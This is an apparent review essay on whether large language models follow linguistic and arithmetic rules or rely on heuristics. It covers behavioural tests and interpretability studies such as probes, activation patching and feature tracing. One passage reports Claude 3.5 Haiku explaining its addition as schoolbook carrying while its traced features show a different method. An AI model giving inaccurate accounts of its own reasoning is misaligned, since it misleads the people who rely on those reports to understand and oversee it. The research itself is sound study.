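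The comparison is evidence that the Bayesian model misses something about how people learn these rules. That model combines a set of logical operators with a procedure for choosing between rules. Gemma may have something closer to people's logical concepts, a more human way of revising a guess, or both. Loo and colleagues say their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Another of their experiments shows that a high score may reveal little about the rule behind it. They asked GPT-4 to state its current rule while labeling the objects. On the 34 rules that need only operators like "and", "or" and "not", it labeled 93.4% of the later objects correctly, almost exactly the human average. But its final stated rule accounted for all the labels in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model's most probable rule. When the true rule was "blue or green", for example,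 GPT-4 left out blue circles, which affected only about one label in twenty.

### Errors that depend on probability

A description can predict errors without naming any heuristic. Language models mostly learn by predicting the next word of internet text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore expected models to be more accurate on other tasks when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task.

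Decoding a simple cipher can help test rival descriptions of the same outputs. In the rot-13 cipher, each letter stands for the one 13 places away in the alphabet, so "Fgnl urer" means "Stay here". Anyone who can decode it letter by letter can decode nonsense as easily as a normal sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

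Bayes' rule shows why one might expect this:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a system applied the cipher perfectly, only one answer could have produced the coded text, so the last factor wouldn't matter. When its decoding of the letters is slightly uncertain, several answers remain possible, and the system will be more likely to output those that are more common as text.

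The formula need not correspond to any calculation inside GPT-4. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the work as an example of computational-level analysis, which explains a system by the problem it solves and leaves open the steps it takes. The account can therefore be true alongside a heuristic. It also applies more widely than any heuristic discussed so far, since McCoy and colleagues found effects of probability in five models across 11 tasks.

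The account also includes a weaker prediction, that models will sometimes do better when the input is more probable. Sentences with "told" are much more common than sentences with "promised", yet the GPT-Neo models and Jurassic Jumbo did better with "promised". This doesn't refute the prediction, which only covers what happens "sometimes", but simple word frequencies like these can't explain those models' errors.

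The account held up in at least one later test. In a follow-up paper in late 2024, the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much more accurate than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable. Models have improved greatly since then, so testing the account on current ones would take tasks hard enough that they still make errors, whose rates can be compared between probable and improbable answers.

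### If language has no strict rules

HANS counts any departure from the correct rule as a failure. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object that natural language isn't based on strict rules. In their view, speakers know a huge network of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and function that range from single words to patterns such as "X is the new Y". A strict rule would let any noun fill the gaps, but "Orange is the new black" makes sense and "Orange is the new oil" does not. A model that breaks a strict rule may therefore be behaving as people do.

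The choice of standard can change the verdict. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2023) scored language models' judgments of sentences against fixed labels (grammatical or ungrammatical), and the models did poorly. Jennifer Hu and colleagues (2024) compared models' probabilities with the human judgments from Dentella's study, treating both as matters of degree, and found a strong correlation.

Weissweiler and colleagues also think that inference tests, including HANS, may underestimate language models. People who hear "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" usually look for a way to make sense of both statements, such as a disagreement between doctors, rather than call them a contradiction. This is a fair criticism of some test items, but it doesn't explain the HANS results. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen gave part of HANS to 95 online workers, the workers were right 75% of the time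 when there was entailment and 77% when there was not. The four models scored above 90% in the first case and close to zero in the second, so their mistakes were different from people's.

The objection is more useful as a source of new candidates. For control sentences, a third candidate, besides a crude heuristic and one strict rule for all verbs, is that the model learned each verb separately and learned the common ones better. Its accuracy should then be higher for more common verbs, which a researcher could check. Without specific predictions like this, a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions could fit almost any result. The study of "-ity" and "-ness", which Weissweiler co-wrote, deals with this problem by using a program that has to choose an ending for every invented word.

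### Whether a heuristic can be a representation

The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that relying on a heuristic doesn't rule out having internal representations relevant to the task. He imagines a driver, Maha, who has to pick up her children from school on a route she has never taken. If all we know is that she arrived home with them, we can't tell whether she used a map, tried every road, or took every right turn out of habit. In the last case her driving conforms to a rule, but she doesn't act *in virtue of* the rule. For Yetman, that would require representing it.

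Yetman defines an internal state as representing a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behavior. He asks whether BERT's lexical overlap heuristic could meet this definition. Robustness is the difficulty, because the heuristic works on many ordinary inference datasets but fails on HANS. Yetman answers that it depends on what one wants to explain. Such a representation could help explain BERT's success on the ordinary datasets, but not a general understanding of language.

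This shows that a model can rely on a heuristic and still have representations. It is less clear that BERT would represent the heuristic itself. A network could represent how many words two sentences share and have connections that lead from a high number to the answer "entails". It would then represent the overlap but execute the rule without representing it, as the chess program does with its instruction.

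Outputs can at least rule out the possibility that a model only looks up stored answers. Yetman cites a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Even when they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data, 99.98% of the network's moves were legal in a test on the full range of games, which would be impossible with only a list of memorized games.

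### The same errors from different mechanisms

Such a comparison can identify only the best of the candidates included. The analogy model that best predicted GPT-J's nouns compares only the forms of words, not their meanings. A model that used both might predict them better, and so might a more sophisticated set of rules.

Even a description that matched every output would not show how the model produced them, because two models can make similar errors for different reasons. In the original HANS results, DA and ESIM scored within two percentage points of each other on every part of the test, but their errors had different causes. DA receives no information about word order, so it can't distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". ESIM does receive word order but had not learned to use it for this task. After both models were trained on the additional examples,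 ESIM got 100% of the lexical overlap pairs without entailment right, and DA only 26%.

More outputs helped distinguish the rival descriptions in this case, which they can't do for Quine's equivalent grammars because those agree on every sentence. But the researchers had to retrain both networks to get those outputs, so the new scores apply to altered models.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a close match between a model's behavior and people's can exaggerate how alike they are, because different computations can produce similar outputs. They recommend comparing several models and variants of a model, then disrupting internal components to see whether the match changes as the theory predicts.

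A model whose answers fit the patient rule for control sentences might track who was told something, or it might take the noun after an active verb and the subject of a passive one without tracking anyone's role. Both procedures always give the same name for sentences like "Avery told Casey to come" and "Casey was told by Avery to come", so a researcher would have to examine the model's activations to find out which one it uses.

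## Looking inside the model for the rule

A researcher who suspects that a model picks the nearest noun can inspect its activations as well as its answers. Probes test whether the activations contain a piece of information. Output-layer readout shows which answer would score highest if the model stopped at an earlier layer. Causal interventions test whether changing the activations changes the answer.

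### What each method measures

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and every layer adds to those numbers. By a late layer, the hidden state at "come" in "Avery promised Casey to come" can contain information about all the earlier words.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many such sentences and records the hidden state h at one layer and one position. Each recording gets a label, such as 1 if the first person is the one to come and 0 if the second is. The researcher then fits a small classifier to some of the recordings, usually one that computes only a weighted sum:

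P(first person) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the classifier doesn't change the model. If the classifier does well on recordings it wasn't fitted to, the hidden states contain something that separates the two kinds of sentence.

The model may never use the information a probe finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the accuracy of probes for grammatical structure did not predict the same models' scores on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes for grammatical relations are less accurate when the related words are farther apart or another noun interferes, so a probe can make something like nearest-noun mistakes of its own.

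Output-layer readout, often called the logit lens, involves no fitting. A model normally multiplies only its last hidden state by a large matrix, the output layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer and compares the scores for "Avery" and "Casey". A good result can't come from a classifier that learned the task by itself, but a bad result is ambiguous because training doesn't force the middle layers to produce hidden states that suit the output matrix.

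The most common causal intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "Avery promised Casey to come", saves the activations at one layer, and writes them over the corresponding activations while the model processes "Avery told Casey to come". If the answer switches from "Casey" to "Avery", something in those activations affects the answer. Researchers also knock out components by setting their activations to zero or an average value, and steer models by adding a chosen direction to the hidden state.

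Outputs alone can show that a model fits a rule. Probes and readout can show that it has the information needed to use the rule tacitly, but many mechanisms use the same information. Tacit use is a claim about causes, so testing it requires an intervention, preferably one where the researcher predicts the new answer in advance. Explicit following would also require the model to store a statement of the rule, and none of the studies below looked for one.

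### Three measures on the same control sentences

Lu and colleagues applied all three kinds of method to control sentences. They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with object control and half with subject control. They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families. For each sentence, they used every measure to choose between the same two people.

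They tested the models' answers in two formats. One asked a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?" and compared the probabilities of the two names. The other offered two paraphrases, one for each name. For the readout, they report the layer with the highest accuracy. For the probe, they report the best result from any layer and any of five combinations of positions (the two names and the second verb). These are the results for the three main models, where "Instruct" means that a model had extra training in following instructions:

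| Model | Format | Object control, answers | Subject control, answers | Subject control, best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | question | 37.5% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | paraphrase | 75.0% | 54.2% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | question | 58.3% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | paraphrase | 70.8% | 50.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | question | 83.3% | 79.2% | 100% |
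| Qwen3-14B Instruct | paraphrase | 95.8% | 58.3% | 100% |

The largest gap in the study is in the third row, where the small Instruct model answered 25.0% of subject-control questions correctly and the probe got 90.3%. Readout got 66.7%. The 14B model is more than 20 times as large but still got only 58.3% right in the paraphrase format, compared with 100% for the probe. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who performs the second action, but that their outputs favor a surface shortcut anyway.

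When the Instruct models make errors, they tend to choose the nearest noun. The same tendency has been reported for children, but the GPT-Neo models showed the opposite one in 2022. The direction also varies within a single model family. With questions, the 0.6B Base model did much better on subject control than on object control, as the first-noun rule would predict. The object-control sentences were also all active, so the patient rule fits the Instruct models' errors as well as the nearest-noun rule does.

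The order of the options may explain part of the gap. In the study's example of the paraphrase format, option A has the first name and option B the second. If that order was fixed, a preference for option B would look the same as a preference for the nearest noun. Lu and colleagues ran two further tests that averaged over both orders, and they rule out an effect of order because the 0.6B Instruct model's overall accuracy stayed low, at 50.0% and 56.2%. But on subject control alone it scored 50.0% and 64.6%, so its preference for the nearest noun had disappeared. The 14B model got 93.8% and 95.8% of the subject-control items right, so little of its gap remains to be explained.

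### What the probe could be reading

With 24 subject-control items, each item changes a score by about four percentage points. The study's estimated 95% confidence intervals for individual scores are 23 to 42 points wide. The 0.6B Instruct model's answers were 12.5 points below the probe in English and 53.1 points below it in Chinese, averaged over both formats and both kinds of control.

Picking the best probe inflates its score. The 14B model has 40 layers, so five combinations of positions give about 200 probes. If 200 classifiers guessed independently on 24 items, the best would usually get 18 or 19 right. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, and luck can't explain a score of 100%. But selection helps produce one of the study's main findings, that in all seven models the answers scored no higher than the readout and the readout no higher than the probe. The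 method favors that order because the answer score is an average over two formats, the readout score is the best from many layers, and the probe score is the best from many layers and positions.

A more serious problem is that the first person named is the right answer in every subject-control sentence and in no object-control sentence. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognizing "promised" and a few other verbs, without any information about who leaves. Lu and colleagues checked for this by training the probe without the sentences that used a given verb, then testing it on those sentences. For the 0.6B Instruct model, accuracy on subject control fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, about what guessing would give. So the probe in the study's most striking comparison had mostly learned particular verbs. The other five small models also failed the check.

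The 14B model passed, scoring 98.6% before the change and 97.2% after. Its hidden states must have something in common across subject-control verbs. The German sentences all used "versprach", and the probe classified them without having been trained on any German subject control. It had been trained on "promised", which means the same thing, so similarity of meaning may have helped.

Even this result doesn't distinguish "the verb is of the promising kind" from "the first person is the one who leaves", because the two always go together in the test sentences. A passive such as "Mary was told by John to leave" separates them, since the verb is of the telling kind but the first person leaves. Testing the 14B model's probe on passives would show which of the two it detects.

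### Moving activations between sentences

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the information the probe found affects the answers. They took the direction in the hidden state that best separated the two kinds of control and added it to the 0.6B Instruct model's activations at various strengths, with the sign that should have favored the correct answer. This corrected none of the 18 subject-control questions that the model had got wrong. Reversing the sign didn't turn any of its correct object-control answers into errors either. A probe can evidently separate the sentences well using a direction that the output doesn't depend on.

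Patching did affect the models' answers. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the two names and the second verb with those from another sentence in the same language and with the same kind of control. They compared donor sentences the model had answered correctly with donors it had answered wrongly. At layer 26 of the 0.6B Instruct model, correct donors repaired wrong subject-control answers more often than wrong donors did, by 37 percentage points. That layer comes ten layers after the one where the probe worked best. In two Base models, the largest effects were 21 and 24 points and occurred at or near the probe's best layer.

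Lu and colleagues infer that instruction training moves the usable form of the information to later layers. The 14B Instruct model showed a similar delay of ten layers, with a smaller effect of 19 points. However, only the 0.6B models were a pair from before and after instruction training. The Instruct version in that pair answered just six subject-control questions correctly, which left few correct donors.

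These experiments help locate where the answer becomes fixed, but they don't reveal a component that picks the nearest noun. To find one, someone would have to change only what the model represents about distance and see the answer switch to the other name.

### The margin between 110 cm and 1.2 m

Sasaki and colleagues came closer to this kind of test, in a task where it is easier to write down rival accounts. In questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", the correct answer depends on what they call the quantity margin:

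QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

The two numbers are r₁ and r₂, and s(u) is the size of a unit, here in meters. The logarithms are to base 10. If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger. For the example, this gives

QM = log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

so 1.2 m is larger, but only just. The first two terms make up the numeral difference, about +1.96, and the last two make up the unit difference, −2. Each points strongly to a different answer, and they almost cancel out.

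The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. All the models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. In one set of tests, accuracy was 100% for margins between 1 and 2 in either direction and 75% to 79% for margins within 0.2 of zero.

Mistakes on close comparisons aren't yet evidence of a heuristic, because a model that converted the units properly but imprecisely would make them too. To compare explanations, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models, simple equations that predict how strongly the language model favors the first quantity over the second. They measured that preference by the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers. They fitted each surrogate to 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others. The score, R², is the share of the variation in preference that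 the surrogate accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of about 0 is no better than always predicting the average preference.

These are the scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where "near the boundary" means a margin within 0.2 of zero:

| What the surrogate receives | All questions | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity converted to a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
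| The exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Near the boundary, the two crude cues predict most of the model's preference, while the quantity that determines the correct answer predicts almost none of it. Cues based on the first digit or the number of digits do much worse.

The comparison somewhat understates the margin's predictive value, because a linear equation can't predict much from a number that hardly varies, and near the boundary every margin is close to zero. When the researchers replaced the equations with small neural networks, the margin's score near the boundary rose to 0.356, against 0.736 for a network given the exact numeral and unit differences. The second network's advantage shows that the preference depends on how the margin divides between numbers and units, which would not affect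 a model that only compared converted lengths. It doesn't show that the language model doesn't use the margin, because the network could have recovered the margin by adding its two inputs.

The crude cues also can't fully explain the model's answers. They are the same for "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", since the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit in both, but the correct answers differ. To the extent that a model gets both questions right, it must be using finer information. An accuracy of 75% to 79% near the boundary suggests that it often does, although some of those questions have the same unit on both sides and are easy for the crude cues. When the questions mixed metric and imperial lengths, the crude cues scored −0.060 near the boundary, slightly worse than predicting the average, while a surrogate with the full list of candidate cues still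 reached 0.636.

### Swapping the differences

For the causal test, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for parts of the hidden state that behave like the variables in a proposed explanation. They proposed that the model computes a numeral difference and a unit difference. The procedure learned from 20,000 examples how to rotate the hidden state so that one block of 512 numbers would carry the numeral difference and another block the unit difference. They then ran the model on one question while replacing the first block with the same block from a second question, and the other block with the same block from a third.

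Suppose the first question is "110 cm or 1.2 m", and the model answers "1.2 m". The numeral difference comes from "8 cm or 2 km", which gives log 8 − log 2, or about +0.60. The unit difference comes from "7 m or 50 cm", which gives +2. The sum is now positive, so if the explanation is right, the model should switch to "110 cm".

In a version of the test that used the same questions for every explanation, the model's answers matched the predictions 89.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 80.8% when the proposed variables were the two lengths on a common scale, and 80.5% and 77.7% for two other alternatives. Two controls, swapping the contents of the two learned blocks and using random rotations, each lowered the figure to about 50%.

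This is good evidence that the model's hidden states contain numeral and unit differences that affect its answers. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a heuristic, because the predictions came from adding the two exact differences, which gives the quantity margin, and checking whether the sum was positive. A model that computed and added both differences exactly would pass this test perfectly and never make a mistake. The evidence that the model combines the differences crudely comes from the surrogates, which only describe its outputs.

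Sasaki and colleagues write that their analyses "neither uniquely identify the computational mechanisms" nor completely rule out other explanations, including exact computation. They also say that one model may contain both heuristic and exact processes. They restrict their findings to short, immediate answers. A related model that wrote out its reasoning first often converted the units explicitly.

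### Neurons that respond to patterns of numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from the network's components and worked toward a description. They studied whether models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, answer prompts like "226 − 68 =" with a general algorithm or from memory. They concluded that the models do neither and instead rely on a "bag of heuristics".

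The researchers first patched in activations from unrelated prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", to find the parts of the network that matter. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe could recover the answer reliably only from that position, starting at layer 16. They then patched individual neurons, the units of an MLP. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

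Many of these neurons responded to recognizable patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to results with a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. According to the researchers, several such neurons each raise the score of "158" a little, and together they make it the most probable answer to "226 − 68 =".

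To classify the neurons, the researchers made a list of candidate patterns and compared each neuron with each pattern. If a pattern covered 1,000 prompts, for example, they found the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active. For patterns in the result, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer's score. They counted a neuron as implementing the pattern if at least 60% of the prompts were in both sets. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator matched at least one pattern.

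The standard is easier to meet for some patterns than for others. About half of all prompts start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still reach an overlap of about 50%. For a pattern that covers a tenth of the prompts, an unrelated neuron would reach only about 10%. Each neuron also had many patterns it could match, including up to 83 based on remainders for each of the two numbers and for the result. The researchers chose the 60% threshold by estimating the number of wrong classifications by hand, and they acknowledge that the patterns are ones people find natural. The 91% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the results of removing neurons.

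In the first experiment, they knocked out all the neurons that matched one pattern. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. In the second, they took one prompt at a time and knocked out neurons whose patterns fitted it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing equally many neurons whose patterns didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, removing 25 of the matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training that they examined.

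So the researchers could tell from the numbers in a prompt which neurons the answer would depend on. This is the sort of shared cause that Davies required for tacit knowledge, although each neuron covers only a narrow pattern. Removing neurons doesn't show that the patterns are shortcuts, since breaking parts of an exact calculator would also produce wrong answers.

The account was less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. One hypothesis was that the model goes wrong when too few neurons match a prompt, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the prompts the model got wrong. That explains the errors after the fact, but nobody could use it to predict a particular wrong answer to a new subtraction.

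### Rival accounts of the same additions

Other researchers looked at many of the same models and found something more like an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a later version of Llama. In their account, the hidden state for a number a contains a component that grows steadily with a, together with the sines and cosines of angles

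2πa / T, for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each angle works like the hand of a clock. The hand for T = 10 goes around once every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. To add a and b, the model would turn the hand for a by the angle for b.

To test this, they replaced GPT-J's hidden state for a number with one computed from their formula. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state, so the formula captures most of what the model uses. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods in the same model.

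Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. In their example, the model is adding 347 and 231 (578) when the researchers overwrite the neurons for the units digit with their activations from 261 + 512 (773). The answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. They conclude that models don't rely "merely" on heuristics but have a structured process.

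The swaps are more informative than removals because they test for a specific wrong answer. A model can lose accuracy for many reasons, but few explanations would predict 573. However, the model often didn't give the predicted answer, and the main experiments avoided sums that require carrying.

The three accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 matches a pattern in Nikankin and colleagues' list, but it could also respond to one position on a ten-step clock or belong to the group that handles the units digit. The accounts differ on how such neurons are organized, so only a test of that organization can distinguish between them.

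In a follow-up study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) examined how general the mechanism is by comparing bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They found a small set of neurons that was important in all three formats and mostly responded to the same kinds of pattern in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

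The result counts against the idea that the model has a separate list of answers for each format. But the researchers copied the activations at the last position, in layers where a probe can already decode the answer. The transfer may have copied an answer that was already computed, so it doesn't show that these neurons computed it.

### Whether many cues make a heuristic

Sasaki and colleagues took the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic study but defined "heuristic" differently. In the arithmetic study, a neuron implements a heuristic if it responds to a recognizable pattern of numbers. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue heuristic if relying on it alone would sometimes give a wrong answer.

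The neuron that supports results between 150 and 180 differs from a heuristic in the usual sense, such as "pick the larger number", which makes predictable errors. When the neuron is active for a subtraction with a result in that range, its support is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't determine which number in the range is the answer.

Several incomplete cues can together give an exact answer. For example, 158 is the only number that is between 150 and 159 and ends in 8. Llama3-8B got 97% of its additions right. Saying that it "uses a heuristic" for addition would suggest that its errors follow a simple rule, but nobody has found one.

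In the quantity study, both the numeral difference and the unit difference affect the answer. So the claim that the model uses the numeral difference is well supported, but the claim that it picks the larger number is false for the many questions where the unit difference outweighs the numeral difference.

A model could treat control sentences in the same way. One component might favor the nearest noun while another responds to the verb, and nearest-noun errors would appear whenever the verb component was too weak. The nearest-noun rule would describe one influence on the answer. A researcher could measure the strength of that influence by changing the distance information while leaving the verb's contribution alone. Nobody has published that experiment for "told" and "promised".

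## What models say about the rules behind their answers

A researcher can ask a model which rule it used instead of examining its activations. Quine held that speakers are guided by a rule only if they can state it, but a correct statement of a rule is poor evidence that the rule caused the behavior. Suppose a model is asked who will come, given the sentence "Avery promised Casey to come". It answers "Avery" and explains that with "promised", the person promising performs the action. The explanation is correct and the answer fits it. But a component that copies the first name to the output would have given the same answer, and the model could have learned the explanation from grammar books in its training text.

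### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found a case much like this in arithmetic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLPs, made up of units called features that often respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

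For "calc: 36+59=", they found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, leading from a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles only the last digits, leading from a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path determines the answer alone, but together they give 95. Similarly, the neurons in Llama3-8B each support a range of answers.

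The researchers then asked the model in ordinary words for the sum, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced this answer and found the same features as before. So the answer fits the schoolbook rule, and the model can state that rule, but something else seems to have produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to how it learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made correct answers more probable. Nothing in this training forces the model's explanation to match its method.

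The stated method is partly right, since both methods add 6 and 9 and keep the 5. They differ in how they get the tens digit, which depends on the carried 1 in the schoolbook method. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a feature for "1 plus 2" could show which method the model uses. A model that carries should lose the extra ten and answer 83, while a model with two independent paths should answer 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3.

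Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap in another text, where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the last-digit feature affects the output, but both sums involve a carry, so the swap can't distinguish between the two methods. The substitute network is also imperfect. The researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A carrying mechanism might therefore contribute without appearing in the trace.

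### Grading the rule as well as the answer

In a larger study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared stated rules with answers on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, which covers simple concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each color, and could run Python code. They had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words.

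The researchers classified each rule by hand. An "intended" rule uses the concept the puzzle is about, an "unintended" rule fits the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule fit every example and happened to give the correct grid.

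The last four columns of the table divide the correct grids by the rule that came with each one. The human data come from an earlier study.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
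| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is the least certain, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the gap between people and o3 would almost disappear. People also saw pictures instead of the numbers that stood for colors, so they couldn't have based a rule on those numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also found that people's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

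The models may not have used the rules they stated. In this condition, the finished grid matched the stated rule in 92% to 98% of the cases the researchers could judge, and the researchers treat the rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. But a match shows only that one grid fits the rule. In the middle-color puzzle, the intended rule and Claude's sorting rule give the same grid, so the grid can't show which rule produced it.

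A model's stated rule is better evidence of how it reached its answer when the rule is unusual. Claude 3.5 Haiku explains carrying the way it is taught in school, so imitation easily accounts for that explanation. Few people would explain the middle-color puzzle by sorting the least frequent numbers, so that rule is less likely to come from imitation. Renumbering the colors would directly test whether Claude's answer depended on the order of the numbers. If it did, some renumberings should change which color Claude picks, even though the middle color stays the same.

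A stated rule may also describe only one response. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, they classified the stated rule the same way all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Models also sometimes stated a rule correctly but gave the wrong grid. When o3 received images instead of numbers, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but completed only 29.2% of the grids correctly. Many of the errors with images seemed to come from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong.

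### Reporting preferences acquired in training

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model to have a particular tendency and then asking the model about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behavior, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward. The examples never described the tendency, but models trained on such gambles could then report that they were risk-seeking.

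Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method to precise numbers. They made up 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

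w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the x's are the option's normalized attributes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted an equation to those choices to estimate the weight on each attribute. The fitted weights correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

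Common sense can't explain this accuracy, because a random weight is as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, since no conversation contained both choices and reports. When the researchers put the same questions to the models without fine-tuning, the reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

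Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation between the models' reports and the fitted weights for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Their reports about preferences they already had also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, though common sense could contribute to those reports.

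Plunkett and colleagues say the models' reports are about "internal processes", but the fitted weights are a surrogate model of the choices. The agreement between the reports and the weights shows that the models can describe a pattern in their own choices that they had no way to guess, but not that they compute a weighted sum. The researchers also take no position on whether the models introspect, since training on the choices might, as a side effect, have made the models disposed to report matching weights.

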